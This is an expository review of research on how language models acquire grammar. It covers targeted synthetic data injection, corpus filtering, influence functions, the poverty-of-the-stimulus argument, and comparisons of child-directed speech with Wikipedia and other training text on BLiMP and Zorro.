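Some of the individual gains are more reliable than others. The targeted model led the next best by 24 to 28 points on "only" and "ever", on "It's herself who Karen criticized" and on "Each book is there disturbing Margaret", and another run would be unlikely to reverse those results. On the other five paradigms it led by 2.7 to 7.9 points, while the ten untargeted models differed from one another by 10 to 20. The 2.7-point lead, on the subject island paradigm, could easily reverse in another run. These five paradigms also include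 two of the four final scores that were clearly above 50%.

Repeated runs would show how large each gain is, and they are feasible at this scale. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) trained GPT-2 models of the same size on corpora with altered function words, such as "the" and "of", and averaged each result over three random seeds. Doing the same here would have required 22 more training runs.

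### Side effects on the rest of the grammar

Replacing one percent of the web text did little harm overall. The control averaged 74.6% over all 67 paradigms, against 74.8% for the baseline. The model trained with the "only" passages averaged 76.1%, and the one trained with passages like "It's herself who Karen criticized" averaged 76.7%.

Scores on individual paradigms changed more than these averages. The "only" model's whole gain came from two paradigms, the targeted one and "Only Bill would ever complain", and its other gains and losses cancelled out. Some losses were large. The model with the echo questions fell from 91.4% to 74.1% on a paradigm that contrasts "The forgotten newspaper article was bad" with "The forgot newspaper article was bad", although six of the other ten models improved on it by at least four points. Renduchintala and Bhatia note that targeting one paradigm can help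 or hurt others, and they leave the reasons to future work on the models' internals.

The averages also allow a rough comparison between injection and scale. The eight gains sum to 195 points, so a model that kept all of them would score 2.9 points higher on BLiMP as a whole, about what the same network gained from each tenfold increase in web text. It is unknown whether the gains would add up, because the passages for one construction disturbed the scores on others so much. If they did, adding eight million tokens of chosen text would raise the BLiMP score about as much as adding 900 million tokens of web pages.

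### How few sentences it takes

Some paradigms improved with far fewer than a million synthetic tokens. Renduchintala and Bhatia repeated the injection at 0.1% and 0.01% of the training text, or about 300 and 30 target sentences. With only about 30 sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", the score on that paradigm rose from 37.2% to 72.3%. With a hundred times as many, it reached 78.9%. None of the ten models trained without such passages scored above 50.8%, so the jump is well outside the variation between runs. They did not try shares above 1%, so it is unknown whether a larger share would raise the scores that stayed near or below 50%.

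Thirty sentences is very few compared with the number of examples of a rare construction that a large corpus can contain by accident. The main experiment had 3,000 target sentences among 100 million tokens, or one for about every 33,000 tokens. Training for 20 epochs gave the model 60,000 exposures to them in total. If a construction occurred once in every billion tokens of web text, a hypothetical rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain it 15,000 times.

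| | Targeted injection, 1% | Targeted injection, 0.01% | Web corpus of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentences with the construction | 3,000 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Times the model meets them | 60,000 (20 epochs) | 600 (20 epochs) | 15,000 (one epoch) |
| Frequency in the text | 1 in 33,000 tokens | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The model trained on the web corpus would see five times as many different examples as the small model with the full dose, and 500 times as many as the small model with the lowest dose. But they would make up a share of its training text 30,000 times smaller than for the small model with the full dose. If only the number of examples mattered, the larger corpus should be enough. Yet Llama 3 70B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, did no better than guessing on "It's herself who Karen criticized". For a corpus that size to contain only 30 examples,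 the construction would have to occur once in 500 billion tokens.

So either this construction is extremely rare on the web, or a fixed number of examples has less effect when the rest of the training data is much larger. Web text may also contain evidence for the wrong sentence. English has many sentences like "It was the queen herself who gave the order", where a verb comes right after "herself who". The same is true of the unacceptable "It's herself who criticized Karen", but not of the acceptable "It's herself who Karen criticized". A model that had learned this pattern from the web would prefer the wrong sentence, and more web text would strengthen the preference.

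### The number of examples and the competition

An older experiment with a simpler piece of grammar separated these influences. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained the masked model BERT many times on Wikipedia, about 2.3 billion tokens, and tested whether it could match verbs to their subjects. They chose 60 verbs that were common in both singular and plural forms, removed every sentence containing them, and put back the exact number each experiment required.

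In the first set of runs, the two forms of each verb appeared equally often, from once each to 10,000 times each. The error rate fell steadily as the frequency rose. To find out why, the researchers trained small classifiers to recover information from BERT's internal activations. The classifiers could identify whether the subject was singular or plural equally well at every frequency, but identifying whether a verb form was singular or plural was hard for rare verbs and easy for common ones. BERT's mistakes on rare verbs therefore came mostly from not knowing the word, rather than not knowing the agreement rule. Wei and colleagues estimated that BERT needed 10 to 100 examples per verb, though in principle one sentence, such as "All of the dogs dax", shows that "dax" is plural.

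In the second set they held one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 appearances and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. BERT made more errors on the first form as the other became more frequent, even though the first form's own frequency had not changed. The classifiers could still tell which form was singular, so BERT had the information it needed but still favored the more common form. The same effect appeared before any manipulation. On nonsense sentences, where only the subject shows which form is right, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the correct one.

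An error rate of 62.5% is a score below 50%, the same kind of failure that Renduchintala and Bhatia tried to repair. Wei and colleagues' result suggests one reason why 3,000 injected sentences might repair some paradigms and only partly repair others. "There is" and "there are" are among the most common ways to begin an English sentence, and the model has to prefer "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" to a sentence that begins that way. The injected sentences raised the score on that paradigm from 23.4% to 51.8%, as if they had cancelled the old preference but were too few to establish a new one. But Wei and colleagues varied the frequency of single words, so extending their result to whole constructions is a guess.

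A model may also learn what to avoid from competition between constructions. English speakers say "explain the problem to Mary" and not "explain Mary the problem", although "give Mary the book" is fine. According to the theory of statistical preemption, learners conclude that the second form is wrong because they keep hearing the first where the second would have worked. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tests this theory by training GPT-2 further on text in which ten such verbs appeared in chosen proportions of the two forms. A measure of preemption rose by 0.73 when the conventional form became three times as frequent, but fell by only 0.29 when the unconventional form did.

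The paper treats this asymmetry as proof that the model does more than track frequency. But if the tripling started from natural frequencies, frequency could still explain the asymmetry, because tripling a common form adds many more sentences than tripling a rare one. The result does make it plausible that adding examples of one construction changes how a model treats competing constructions. Every minimal pair compares two forms, so such an effect would raise the score even if the model learned nothing about the construction itself.

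None of these experiments shows whether the number of examples or their share of the text matters. Wei and colleagues' corpus stayed nearly the same size, so a verb that appeared ten times as often also made up ten times as large a share. The same is true of the dose test. Separating the two would require putting the same 3,000 sentences in corpora of different sizes, such as 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. If the gain shrank as the surrounding text grew, the mix itself would matter. If the gain stayed the same, a large enough corpus would make up for a poor mix, provided it contained the construction.

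### Grammar or a sentence pattern?

The main objection to the injection experiment is that the models may have learned the shape of the test sentences rather than the grammatical rule. The templates that Renduchintala and Bhatia gave to GPT-OSS have the same shape as BLiMP's. For the paradigm with "only", both begin with "only" and a noun, continue with a relative clause, and put "ever" after the auxiliary of the main clause, if there is one. A model could improve its score by learning that sentences of this shape are normal. It would then prefer "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" without knowing where "only" must be to license "ever".

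To guard against narrow imitation, Renduchintala and Bhatia varied the genres, required different words in each passage, and told GPT-OSS to avoid contrived sentence patterns. These measures make it unlikely that a model succeeded by memorising particular sentences, and models can also apply a pattern to new words. BERT's error rate on nonsense sentences was 17.6% for subject-verb combinations that never appeared in the same sentence in its training data, against 15.6% for combinations that did. But varying the words does not rule out that a model learned a fixed sentence template.

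The result on the ninth paradigm might seem to answer the objection. If exposure to a template were enough, sentences like "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" should have raised that score too, but the targeted model got 46.0%, below both the baseline and the control. Renduchintala and Bhatia call this a persistent failure and say that a dose above 1% might resolve it. They add that, more generally, a larger network or a different design might learn better from so few examples.

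However, the objection predicts this failure. In the eight paradigms that improved, the unacceptable sentence departs from the template. "There is each book disturbing Margaret" has a different word order from "Each book is there disturbing Margaret", and the unacceptable sentence about Martin has "that" where the template has a question word. In the ninth, both sentences fit the template. They differ only in the reflexive, "themselves" or "herself", and the right choice depends on which noun c-commands it. A model that had learned only the templates would therefore improve on those eight paradigms but not on the ninth.

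The injected text for that paradigm may also have been less informative than the rest. Its template requires two noun phrases and a reflexive, but the nouns need not differ in number or gender. In an invented example, "The girl who admired Mary hurt herself", the reflexive matches both nouns, so the sentence doesn't show which one it must agree with. If many of the 3,000 sentences were like this, the effective dose was much smaller than 1%. A better test of whether injection can teach c-command would use only sentences in which the two nouns require different reflexives.

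A more direct way to tell whether a model has learned a rule or only a pattern is to check whether the gain extends to other sentences that obey the same rule. Warstadt and colleagues warned against inferring knowledge of a grammatical concept from a single paradigm. The eleven models' scores on all 67 paradigms allow several such comparisons, and the gains mostly do not carry over.

The first concerns gaps. The model trained on sentences like "Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore" rose from 23.8% to 41.2% on that paradigm. The training did not improve its score on a neighbouring paradigm, which tests the same rule in shorter sentences, such as "Nina has learned who most men sound like" against the version with "that". There the targeted model scored 51.9%, the baseline 52.2% and the control 51.2%.

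The rule about "ever" gives a similar result. "Not" must c-command "ever", as "only" must, so "Those turtles that are boring April could not ever break those couches" is acceptable, and moving "not" into the relative clause makes it unacceptable. The baseline chose the acceptable sentence about 63% of the time. The model that had improved by 48.5 points on "only" scored 49.4%, slightly above the control's 46.9%. Models with passages aimed at quite different constructions scored higher, up to 59.4%.

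Two of the nine paradigms test the rule against separating a question word from its noun. The model trained on "David would cure what snake?" scored 42.1% on the pair about Spain and Andrea, and the model trained on that pair scored 39.6% on the pair about David. Both scores are below the baseline.

Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* by controlling how much a model saw of several constructions in which a phrase has moved away from its gap. Linguists treat these constructions as instances of one general pattern. The model could often tell grammatical examples from ungrammatical ones, but it relied on superficial properties of its input rather than a generalisation covering all the constructions. If such models usually learn this way, the narrowness of the gains is not peculiar to synthetic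 text. Models may also learn grammar one construction at a time from web pages. The frequency of each construction would then matter more, because training on common constructions could do little to help a model learn related but rarer ones.

New test pairs could separate the two readings if both sentences followed the injected template and only one was grammatical, such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" against "It's himself who Karen criticized", where Karen is a woman. A model that had learned only the word order would score about 50% on a balanced set of these pairs, while a model that had learned how to match reflexives to their antecedents would score well above that. A second set could test whether the model applies the rule outside the template, with pairs such as "Herself is who Karen criticized" against "Herself is who criticized Karen". Renduchintala and Bhatia have published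 their code, so anyone who repeated their training could run both tests in an afternoon.

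## Learning a construction from related ones

When Renduchintala and Bhatia injected passages for one construction, the score on a related one seldom rose. If models learned every construction only from its own examples, they would never learn one that was missing from the training text. Several groups have tested this by deleting a construction from a corpus, training a new model on the rest, and checking what the model gets right.

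### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence for a construction means training sentences that contain it. Indirect evidence means sentences that contain only related constructions, from which a learner would have to infer that this one is possible. Both are examples of what speakers do say. Many linguists assume children learn from such examples alone, since adults don't tell them which sentences English forbids.

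The line between direct and indirect evidence is hard to draw. One group of BLiMP paradigms tests whether words like "this" agree with their nouns, as in "Raymond is selling this sketch" versus "Raymond is selling this sketches". The sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" shows the same agreement, but researchers who wanted to hide only BLiMP's own nouns from a model counted it as indirect evidence, because "products" is not one of those nouns. The yes/no question "Are those your checkers?" fits both the correct rule for forming such questions and a wrong rule based on word order. Researchers who study how models learn the correct rule therefore count a question as direct evidence only if it fits one rule and not the other. When someone reports that a model learned a construction without direct evidence, the result depends on which sentences they deleted from the training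 data.

### Removing "a beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied the pattern in "a beautiful five days". They found 2,448 examples in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, about one in 4,700 utterances. They trained causal transformers on the whole corpus and on a version without those examples, adding other text so that every model processed the same number of tokens.

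The test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. To pass an item, a model had to score a phrase like "a beautiful five days" above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a five days". Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items. Models trained without any known examples of the construction passed 47%, which is still well above chance, since a model that scored the five versions at random would pass 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent, but all four involve the same correct phrase.

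In another version of the corpus, they replaced the examples with an order that English never allows, as in "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on it passed only 37% of the tests on that order, although they had seen it over two thousand times. The rest of the corpus evidently supported "a beautiful five days" more than the invented order. The models that had never seen the real construction also disfavored "a blue five pencils", as people do.

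To find the source of this support, Misra and Mahowald deleted further material and trained again. Deleting sentences that treated a plural measurement as a single thing, as in "6 months is a long time" and "a few plums", made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. Deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", which have an adjective, a number and a noun in the same order, made almost no difference. Deleting a large amount of random text did less harm than deleting the related sentences.

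Some of the learning relied on a shallower cue, which words tend to occur together. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do in the corpus, and this alone favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Evening out the two frequencies was among the most damaging deletions. Simple models that count sequences of up to four words were sensitive to the same deletion, but they passed none of the test items, so the frequencies of short word sequences cannot fully explain the learning.

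Direct evidence still helped, and its variety mattered as well as its amount. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples into two equal halves, one with a wide range of words in the construction and one with a narrow range. Models usually learned the construction better from the varied half.

### Fifteen filters

In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 15 phenomena in BLiMP. They started with 3.05 million sentences from English Wikipedia and wrote a filter for each phenomenon. One filter deleted every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The remaining text still had such phrases in objects, and agreement in simpler sentences. Other filters deleted sentences with words like "ever" after "only", quantifiers like "many" after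 "there are", and reflexives in sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized". Three filters deleted a construction only where it contained BLiMP's own words. Each filter removed between 0.01% and 18.5% of the sentences.

Patil and colleagues cut every corpus to 2.4 million sentences. They trained five LSTMs and five transformers on each of the 15 filtered corpora and on the unfiltered one, 160 models in total. Scores on the deleted constructions mostly fell only a little and generally stayed well above chance. The larger drops came from deleting subjects with prepositional phrases, "only" with "ever", and quantifiers after "there".

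The transformers predicted Wikipedia text better than the LSTMs, which had almost the same number of parameters. But the two designs did not differ significantly on the constructions deleted from their training data, either in their scores or in how far the scores fell. The LSTMs' scores fell less on "only", and the transformers' scores fell less on "there" and on subjects with prepositional phrases.

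If accuracy drops only slightly when the direct evidence for a construction is deleted, the indirect evidence may have been enough, or the model may never have learned the construction. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five transformers of the same design on the same unfiltered text. These models scored 55% on "It's herself who Karen criticized" and 31% on "Should I ever join?", so deleting the direct evidence for either could do little harm.

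### Which sentences carry the evidence

Patil and colleagues showed that indirect evidence exists without identifying it. Dai and colleagues searched for it with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one sentence were missing from its training text:

change in test error after removing sentence i ≈ (1/N) · q · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. The vector q is the direction in which a small parameter change would most increase the error on the minimal pairs, and gᵢ is the direction that would most increase the error in predicting sentence i. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the training error curves in each direction. When q and gᵢ point in similar directions, learning to predict sentence i also helps the model choose the grammatical sentence in each pair.

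For each of the 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues set aside the direct evidence, picked the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, and retrained the models without them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 44 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 points. The difference was 42 points for "only" with "ever", where the models had scored 82%, so their success there depended on a small part of the corpus.

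The influential sentences often shared structure with the tested ones. For reflexives after a relative clause, they included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive but no relative clause. The structures targeted by the filters were typically 4.7 times as common in the influential sentences as in random ones, but the influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the tested ones. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered scores by 2.2 points on average for others in the same BLiMP category and by 0.4 for those in other categories. Evidence for one construction therefore helps a model learn related ones, but only weakly, which fits the narrow gains from injection.

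Direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. For the rarest constructions, this share is low partly because the corpus has so few examples. A construction that occurs in 0.01% of sentences has about 240 examples, which could make up at most 0.4% of the 60,000. The influence scores also target BLiMP's templates, so some of the damage may be to preferences about those templates rather than to grammar in general.

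### A preference learned from the whole language

Sometimes the indirect evidence is a tendency found throughout English. Speakers can say "gave the boy the book" or "gave the book to the boy", and they usually put the shorter phrase first. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, trained small models on 88 million words and measured how strongly the difference in length between the two phrases predicted the order a model preferred. A correlation of 0 would mean that the preference did not rise or fall with this difference. The closer the correlation is to −1, the more consistently the preference shifted towards putting the shorter phrase first as the difference grew.

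Yao and colleagues measured the preference for putting the shorter phrase first as a correlation, which was −0.43 with natural text. It weakened to −0.33 when every dative sentence also appeared in the other order, so that the datives in the training text showed no preference, and to −0.24 when all datives were deleted. The preference disappeared, at 0.03, only when they reversed every dative. In a last set of runs, they deleted the datives and similar sentences, then rearranged the phrases in all the others. Models trained on short-first text still preferred short-first datives. Models trained on random or long-first text showed no clear preference, but the preference reversed when the main word of each phrase also came last.

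Other results are less favourable to indirect evidence. Yao and colleagues report that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) found it less important than direct evidence. Yao and colleagues also cite work in which models mostly memorise the order of fixed pairs such as "peanut butter and jelly" and generalise little to new pairs.

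### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists have argued about indirect evidence since the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky put forward what became known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. In outline:

1. Speakers know a certain rule R.
2. The sentences they heard as children do not determine R, because those sentences also fit at least one wrong rule.
3. So something innate and specific to language leads children to R.

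Evidence for the first premise has to come from people, but the deletion experiments bear on the second. If a network with no built-in grammar learns R from text that contains no direct evidence for it, the rest of the text must contain enough information to learn R, and nothing innate is needed to explain how R could be learned. A network's failure is weaker evidence, because a better general learner might succeed on the same text, and children can also learn from meaning, vision and conversation.

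Defenders of the argument object that language models learn from far more text than any child. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) points out that young adults pass the American law school admission test without having read trillions of sentences. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) says that people learn language despite a poor stimulus, whereas models learn it because of a rich one. This objection is fair against evidence from GPT-4 or Llama. It is weaker against Misra and Mahowald's evidence, which comes from training on 100 million words, though that is still more than most children hear by the age of five.

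### Yes/no questions

The standard test case is the yes/no question. To turn "The boy who has talked can read" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary of the main clause, which gives "Can the boy who has talked read?" A learner could instead conclude that the first auxiliary moves, and produce "Has the boy who talked can read?" Nearly all the questions that children hear fit both rules, but children reliably favour the main-clause rule.

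Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million words of speech to children from the CHILDES transcripts. They gave each model six versions of a question and recorded which one it assigned the highest probability. The correct version was the second-rarest choice. The models most often chose questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which put the first auxiliary at the front. Two of the six versions followed a purely structural pattern, but the models chose them only 26% to 27% of the time.

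In a second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained the models on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions. The models nearly always began ordinary questions with the right word. When the two rules gave different results, the models' questions fit the word-order rule more often than the structural one. Training the models first to predict the CHILDES text made no consistent difference. The researchers concluded that a learner probably needs a bias towards structure, though they could not rule out that some other general learner would succeed.

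In a talk, Warstadt (2023) summarised earlier findings that models trained from scratch on ambiguous questions usually adopted the word-order rule, while models pretrained on large corpora usually adopted the structural one. But large corpora contain some questions that distinguish the two rules, so the pretrained models may have learned the structural rule from direct evidence.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) removed that doubt for about as much language as a child experiences. The researchers built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of it transcribed speech, and deleted the direct evidence for four phenomena. In matching corpora, they restored the evidence for questions and reflexives at its natural rate, about 0.2% and 0.07% of sentences respectively. The table gives the transformers' scores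 in percent on pairs where guessing would score 50%. The last column is for OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages.

| Phenomenon | 10M words, filtered | 10M, unfiltered rate | 50M, filtered | 50M, unfiltered rate | 100M, unfiltered | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
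| Reflexives | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

The "wanna" pairs test whether a model accepts "When do you wanna laugh?" but rejects "Who do you wanna laugh?" GPT-2 did worse than guessing on them, probably because people rarely write "wanna". A model trained on 10 million words of more suitable text did better, even though GPT-2 was trained on far more text.

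Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn all four phenomena to some degree from indirect evidence. This is convincing for islands and, at 50 million words, for reflexives, but not for questions. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words, trained on the same filtered 10 million words, scored 60.7% on questions, better than the transformer, and 77.4% on "wanna", about the same as the transformer. Neither more text nor the natural amount of direct evidence raised the transformers' scores on questions clearly above chance, while children in one earlier experiment improved from 38% to 80% between about four and five years old. The children's task was different, so only the direction of change is comparable.

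The results on questions therefore do not refute the second premise for this rule and this kind of learner, but the results on islands count against it. Researchers disagree about whether either set of results shows anything about children. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) argues that such experiments depend on strong assumptions about data, training and tests, and that language models and infants probably learn in quite different ways.

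### Rarity and failure

If models fail on some constructions because those constructions are rare in the training text, models should score higher on more common ones. Patil and colleagues' filters give a rough frequency for each construction, and Dai and colleagues' models, trained on the same Wikipedia text without filtering, give the scores.

| Construction | Share of sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|
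| A sketch of lights doesn't appear | 18.5% | 90% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer | 2.76% | 74% |
| Tracy praises those lucky guys | 1.14% | 86% |
| Only Bill would ever complain | 0.09% | 82% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized | 0.01% | 55% |
| Should I ever join? | 0.01% | 31% |

The two rarest constructions have the lowest scores, so frequency matters. But the models did better on "only" with "ever" than on subjects with relative clauses, which are 30 times as common. Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 scored 20.9% on the paradigm about the position of "only" after training on 100 million tokens of web text. The models here must have scored at least 64% on it, because their 82% on "only" with "ever" is the average of that paradigm and one other. Evidently a small model can learn the pattern from a modest amount of ordinary text.

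Even the counts are hard to interpret, because a phrase can have more than one use. "Much less" means "let alone" in "He has not been put on trial, much less found guilty", but makes a comparison in "John worked much less than Mary". Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, tested eight models from the 2024 BabyLM challenge by hiding words and recording the probability that each model gave to the right one. In the best model's 100 million words of training text, "much less" occurred 765 times and "let alone" 439 times. Yet the model gave the hidden words of "let alone" a probability of about 94%, and those of "much less" only 52% to 62%. Only about 100 of the 765 cases of "much less" had the meaning of "let alone", and the comparative use probably obscured that meaning.

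When one noun was hidden in a phrase that repeats a noun around "upon", such as "day upon day", the same model gave the right noun an average probability of 81%, even for phrases absent from its training text. The version trained on 10 million words gave it 18%, so learning the general pattern took a fair amount of text. The model trained on more text was barely better than chance at telling figurative from literal uses of idioms such as "keep your nose clean". An idiom's meaning can't be worked out from the rest of English, so a model has to see each idiom in training.

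Models fail to learn yes/no questions for a different reason. Speech to children contains many of them, but almost all also fit the word-order rule, so more examples do not help. A model can learn a rare construction from common sentences that share its structure, yet fail to learn a common one if its examples support a simpler wrong rule.

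## Kinds of text: speech to children, stories, the web

Developers rarely add constructions to training data one at a time. Choosing film subtitles over Wikipedia changes the frequency of hundreds of constructions, along with sentence length, vocabulary and the amount of repetition. Most researchers who have asked whether models learn grammar better from some kinds of text than others started with the speech that children hear, because children learn so much grammar from so few words.

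### BabyBERTa

Huebner and colleagues wanted a model that psychologists could fairly compare with a six-year-old. By that age, a middle-class English-speaking child has heard at most 10 to 50 million words, while RoBERTa was trained on 30 billion. They trained their model, BabyBERTa, on about 5 million words of American adults' speech to children aged one to six, from the CHILDES database. BabyBERTa had about 8 million parameters, compared with RoBERTa's 125 million, and was trained on each sentence ten times, with different words hidden each time.

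In the main comparison, BabyBERTa scored 80.5% on Zorro and RoBERTa 81.0%. Huebner and colleagues concluded that the small model had gained comparable grammatical knowledge from at least 6,000 times fewer words. Later researchers took this to suggest that speech to children might be better training text than web pages.

The near-tie depended on the scoring method. In standard training for masked models, about one in ten of the words the model has to predict stays visible, so the model can predict it by copying. BabyBERTa's training always hid these words. This difference matters when researchers score whole sentences with nothing hidden, because a model that has learned to copy gives any visible word a high probability, whether or not it is grammatical. The table shows average Zorro scores in percent under both scoring methods.

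| Model | Training text | Whole sentence, nothing hidden | Each token hidden in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 5M words of speech to children | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| BabyBERTa, copying allowed | the same | 60.5 | 77.6 |
| RoBERTa | the same | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 10M words of Wikipedia and books | 64.4 | 78.1 |
| RoBERTa | 30B words | 82.5 | 90.2 |

When the models were scored by hiding each token in turn, the full RoBERTa led BabyBERTa by 12 points, and a RoBERTa trained on 10 million words of ordinary prose matched BabyBERTa. BabyBERTa's headline figure of 80.5% was the best of three training runs, and the average of ten runs was 77.9%. Hugging Face's model card *BabyBERTa 2* gives 80.3% for the best BabyBERTa and 82.6% for RoBERTa on a later version of the test.

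Huebner and colleagues also trained separate BabyBERTa models on speech to children, on Wikipedia, and on Newsela, a collection of 1,911 news articles that professionals had rewritten at four or five levels of difficulty for schoolchildren. The model trained on simplified news scored 79.0%, the one trained on speech 77.2% and the one trained on Wikipedia 73.0%, so both kinds of simple language did better than encyclopedia prose. The Wikipedia model fell furthest behind on paradigms that contain questions.

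### Matching speech against Wikipedia in three languages

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in English, French and German. For each language they paired CHILDES speech with a Wikipedia sample of the same length. The samples ranged from 2.3 million words in French to 4.3 million in English. They trained a causal model and a masked model, each with 13 to 15 million parameters, on each corpus with three random seeds.

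In English, the causal model trained on speech scored higher than its Wikipedia counterpart on Zorro, 76% to 69%. The masked models scored about the same, 66% and 67%, and on BLiMP the choice of corpus made no difference to either kind of model. On a third test, CLAMS, which covers subject–verb agreement in seven kinds of sentence, the Wikipedia models did better in every language. The causal models trained on Wikipedia scored 71% against 60% for those trained on speech in English, 80% against 64% in French and 81% against 69% in German.

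Questions account for the advantage of speech on Zorro. They make up 39.84% of the sentences in the English speech corpus and 0.07% in the Wikipedia sample. The gap is similar in French (31.28% against 0.28%) and German (28.93% against 0.09%). Eight of Zorro's 23 paradigms consist of questions, and on these the causal model trained on speech averaged 79% and the Wikipedia model 56%. On the other 15, the Wikipedia model was slightly ahead, 76% to 75%. The speech model's two largest leads were on the local attractor pairs (91% against 31%) and on "ever" in questions (65% against 8%). Other Wikipedia-trained models also scored very low on "Should Monica ever grin?"

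The Wikipedia model did better than the speech model on some tests. It scored 83% against 55% on agreement across a prepositional phrase, and 93% against 74% on irregular verb forms. A model that matched the better of the two on every paradigm would score about 80% on Zorro, four points more than the speech model and eleven more than the Wikipedia model.

Padovani and colleagues suspected that the tests favoured one corpus or the other through their vocabulary. The word "surgeon", for instance, appears in CLAMS but occurs only three times in the English speech corpus. They therefore built a new agreement test, FIT-CLAMS, in four steps:

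1. They kept only nouns and verbs that occurred in both corpora, in both singular and plural.
2. They sorted these words into ten frequency bands.
3. They chose about ten nouns and ten verbs across the bands, once by the words' frequency in speech and once by their frequency in Wikipedia.
4. They built pairs in which the verb stays the same and the subject changes, such as "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives", and compared the probability of the verb alone.

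The table gives the causal models' scores in percent.

| | Trained on speech, words chosen from speech | Trained on speech, words chosen from Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, words chosen from speech | Trained on Wikipedia, words chosen from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63 | 63 | 72 | 75 |
| French | 78 | 67 | 86 | 88 |
| German | 73 | 69 | 83 | 82 |

The Wikipedia models did better even on words chosen from the speech corpus, so vocabulary does not explain their lead. Padovani and colleagues suggest that the speech models did worse because their training text was repetitive, and a model can predict repetitive text by memorising it. In the English speech corpus, only 27.5% of three-word sequences are distinct, compared with 68.2% in Wikipedia. They also found that word frequency tended to explain less of the behaviour of the more accurate models, but this is weak evidence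 for their explanation because the correlation was only −0.34 and not statistically significant. Parents also say things to toddlers that break the agreement rule, which could make this particular rule harder to learn from speech.

They also ran two of the models that Huebner and colleagues had released, and got 66% and 68% on Zorro. They scored masked models with Kauf and Ivanova's correction for split words, so the scoring method may again partly explain the ten-point difference between the two evaluations of the same kind of model. That difference is larger than most of the differences between corpora.

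### Mixtures, subtitles and invented conversations

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared five corpora of about 29 million words each, using about 24.5 million words of each for training. One was TinyDialogues, which consists of conversations written by GPT-4 involving children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The models were GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-base, each with about 125 million parameters. The table gives their Zorro scores in percent, averaged over three seeds for GPT-2 and two for RoBERTa.

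| Training text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (CHILDES) | 78.3 | 58.4 |
| Synthetic dialogues (TinyDialogues) | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary and Simple English Wikipedia | 78.2 | 60.8 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0 | 62.6 |
| Mixture from the BabyLM challenge | 82.9 | 59.4 |

GPT-2 scored about the same whether it was trained on speech to children, Wikipedia or synthetic dialogue, and it scored highest when trained on the mixture. The mixture's lead of 4.6 points over speech is several times the variation between seeds. Huebner and colleagues had found a similar gain with BabyBERTa, which scored 83.8% when trained on a mixture of speech, simplified news and Wikipedia, and 78.9% when trained on Wikipedia alone. The all-Wikipedia corpus probably contained more words, since its sentences were about four times as long as those in the speech. In both studies, the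 mixture probably did better because each kind of text supplies constructions that the others lack, as the paradigm scores for speech and Wikipedia suggest.

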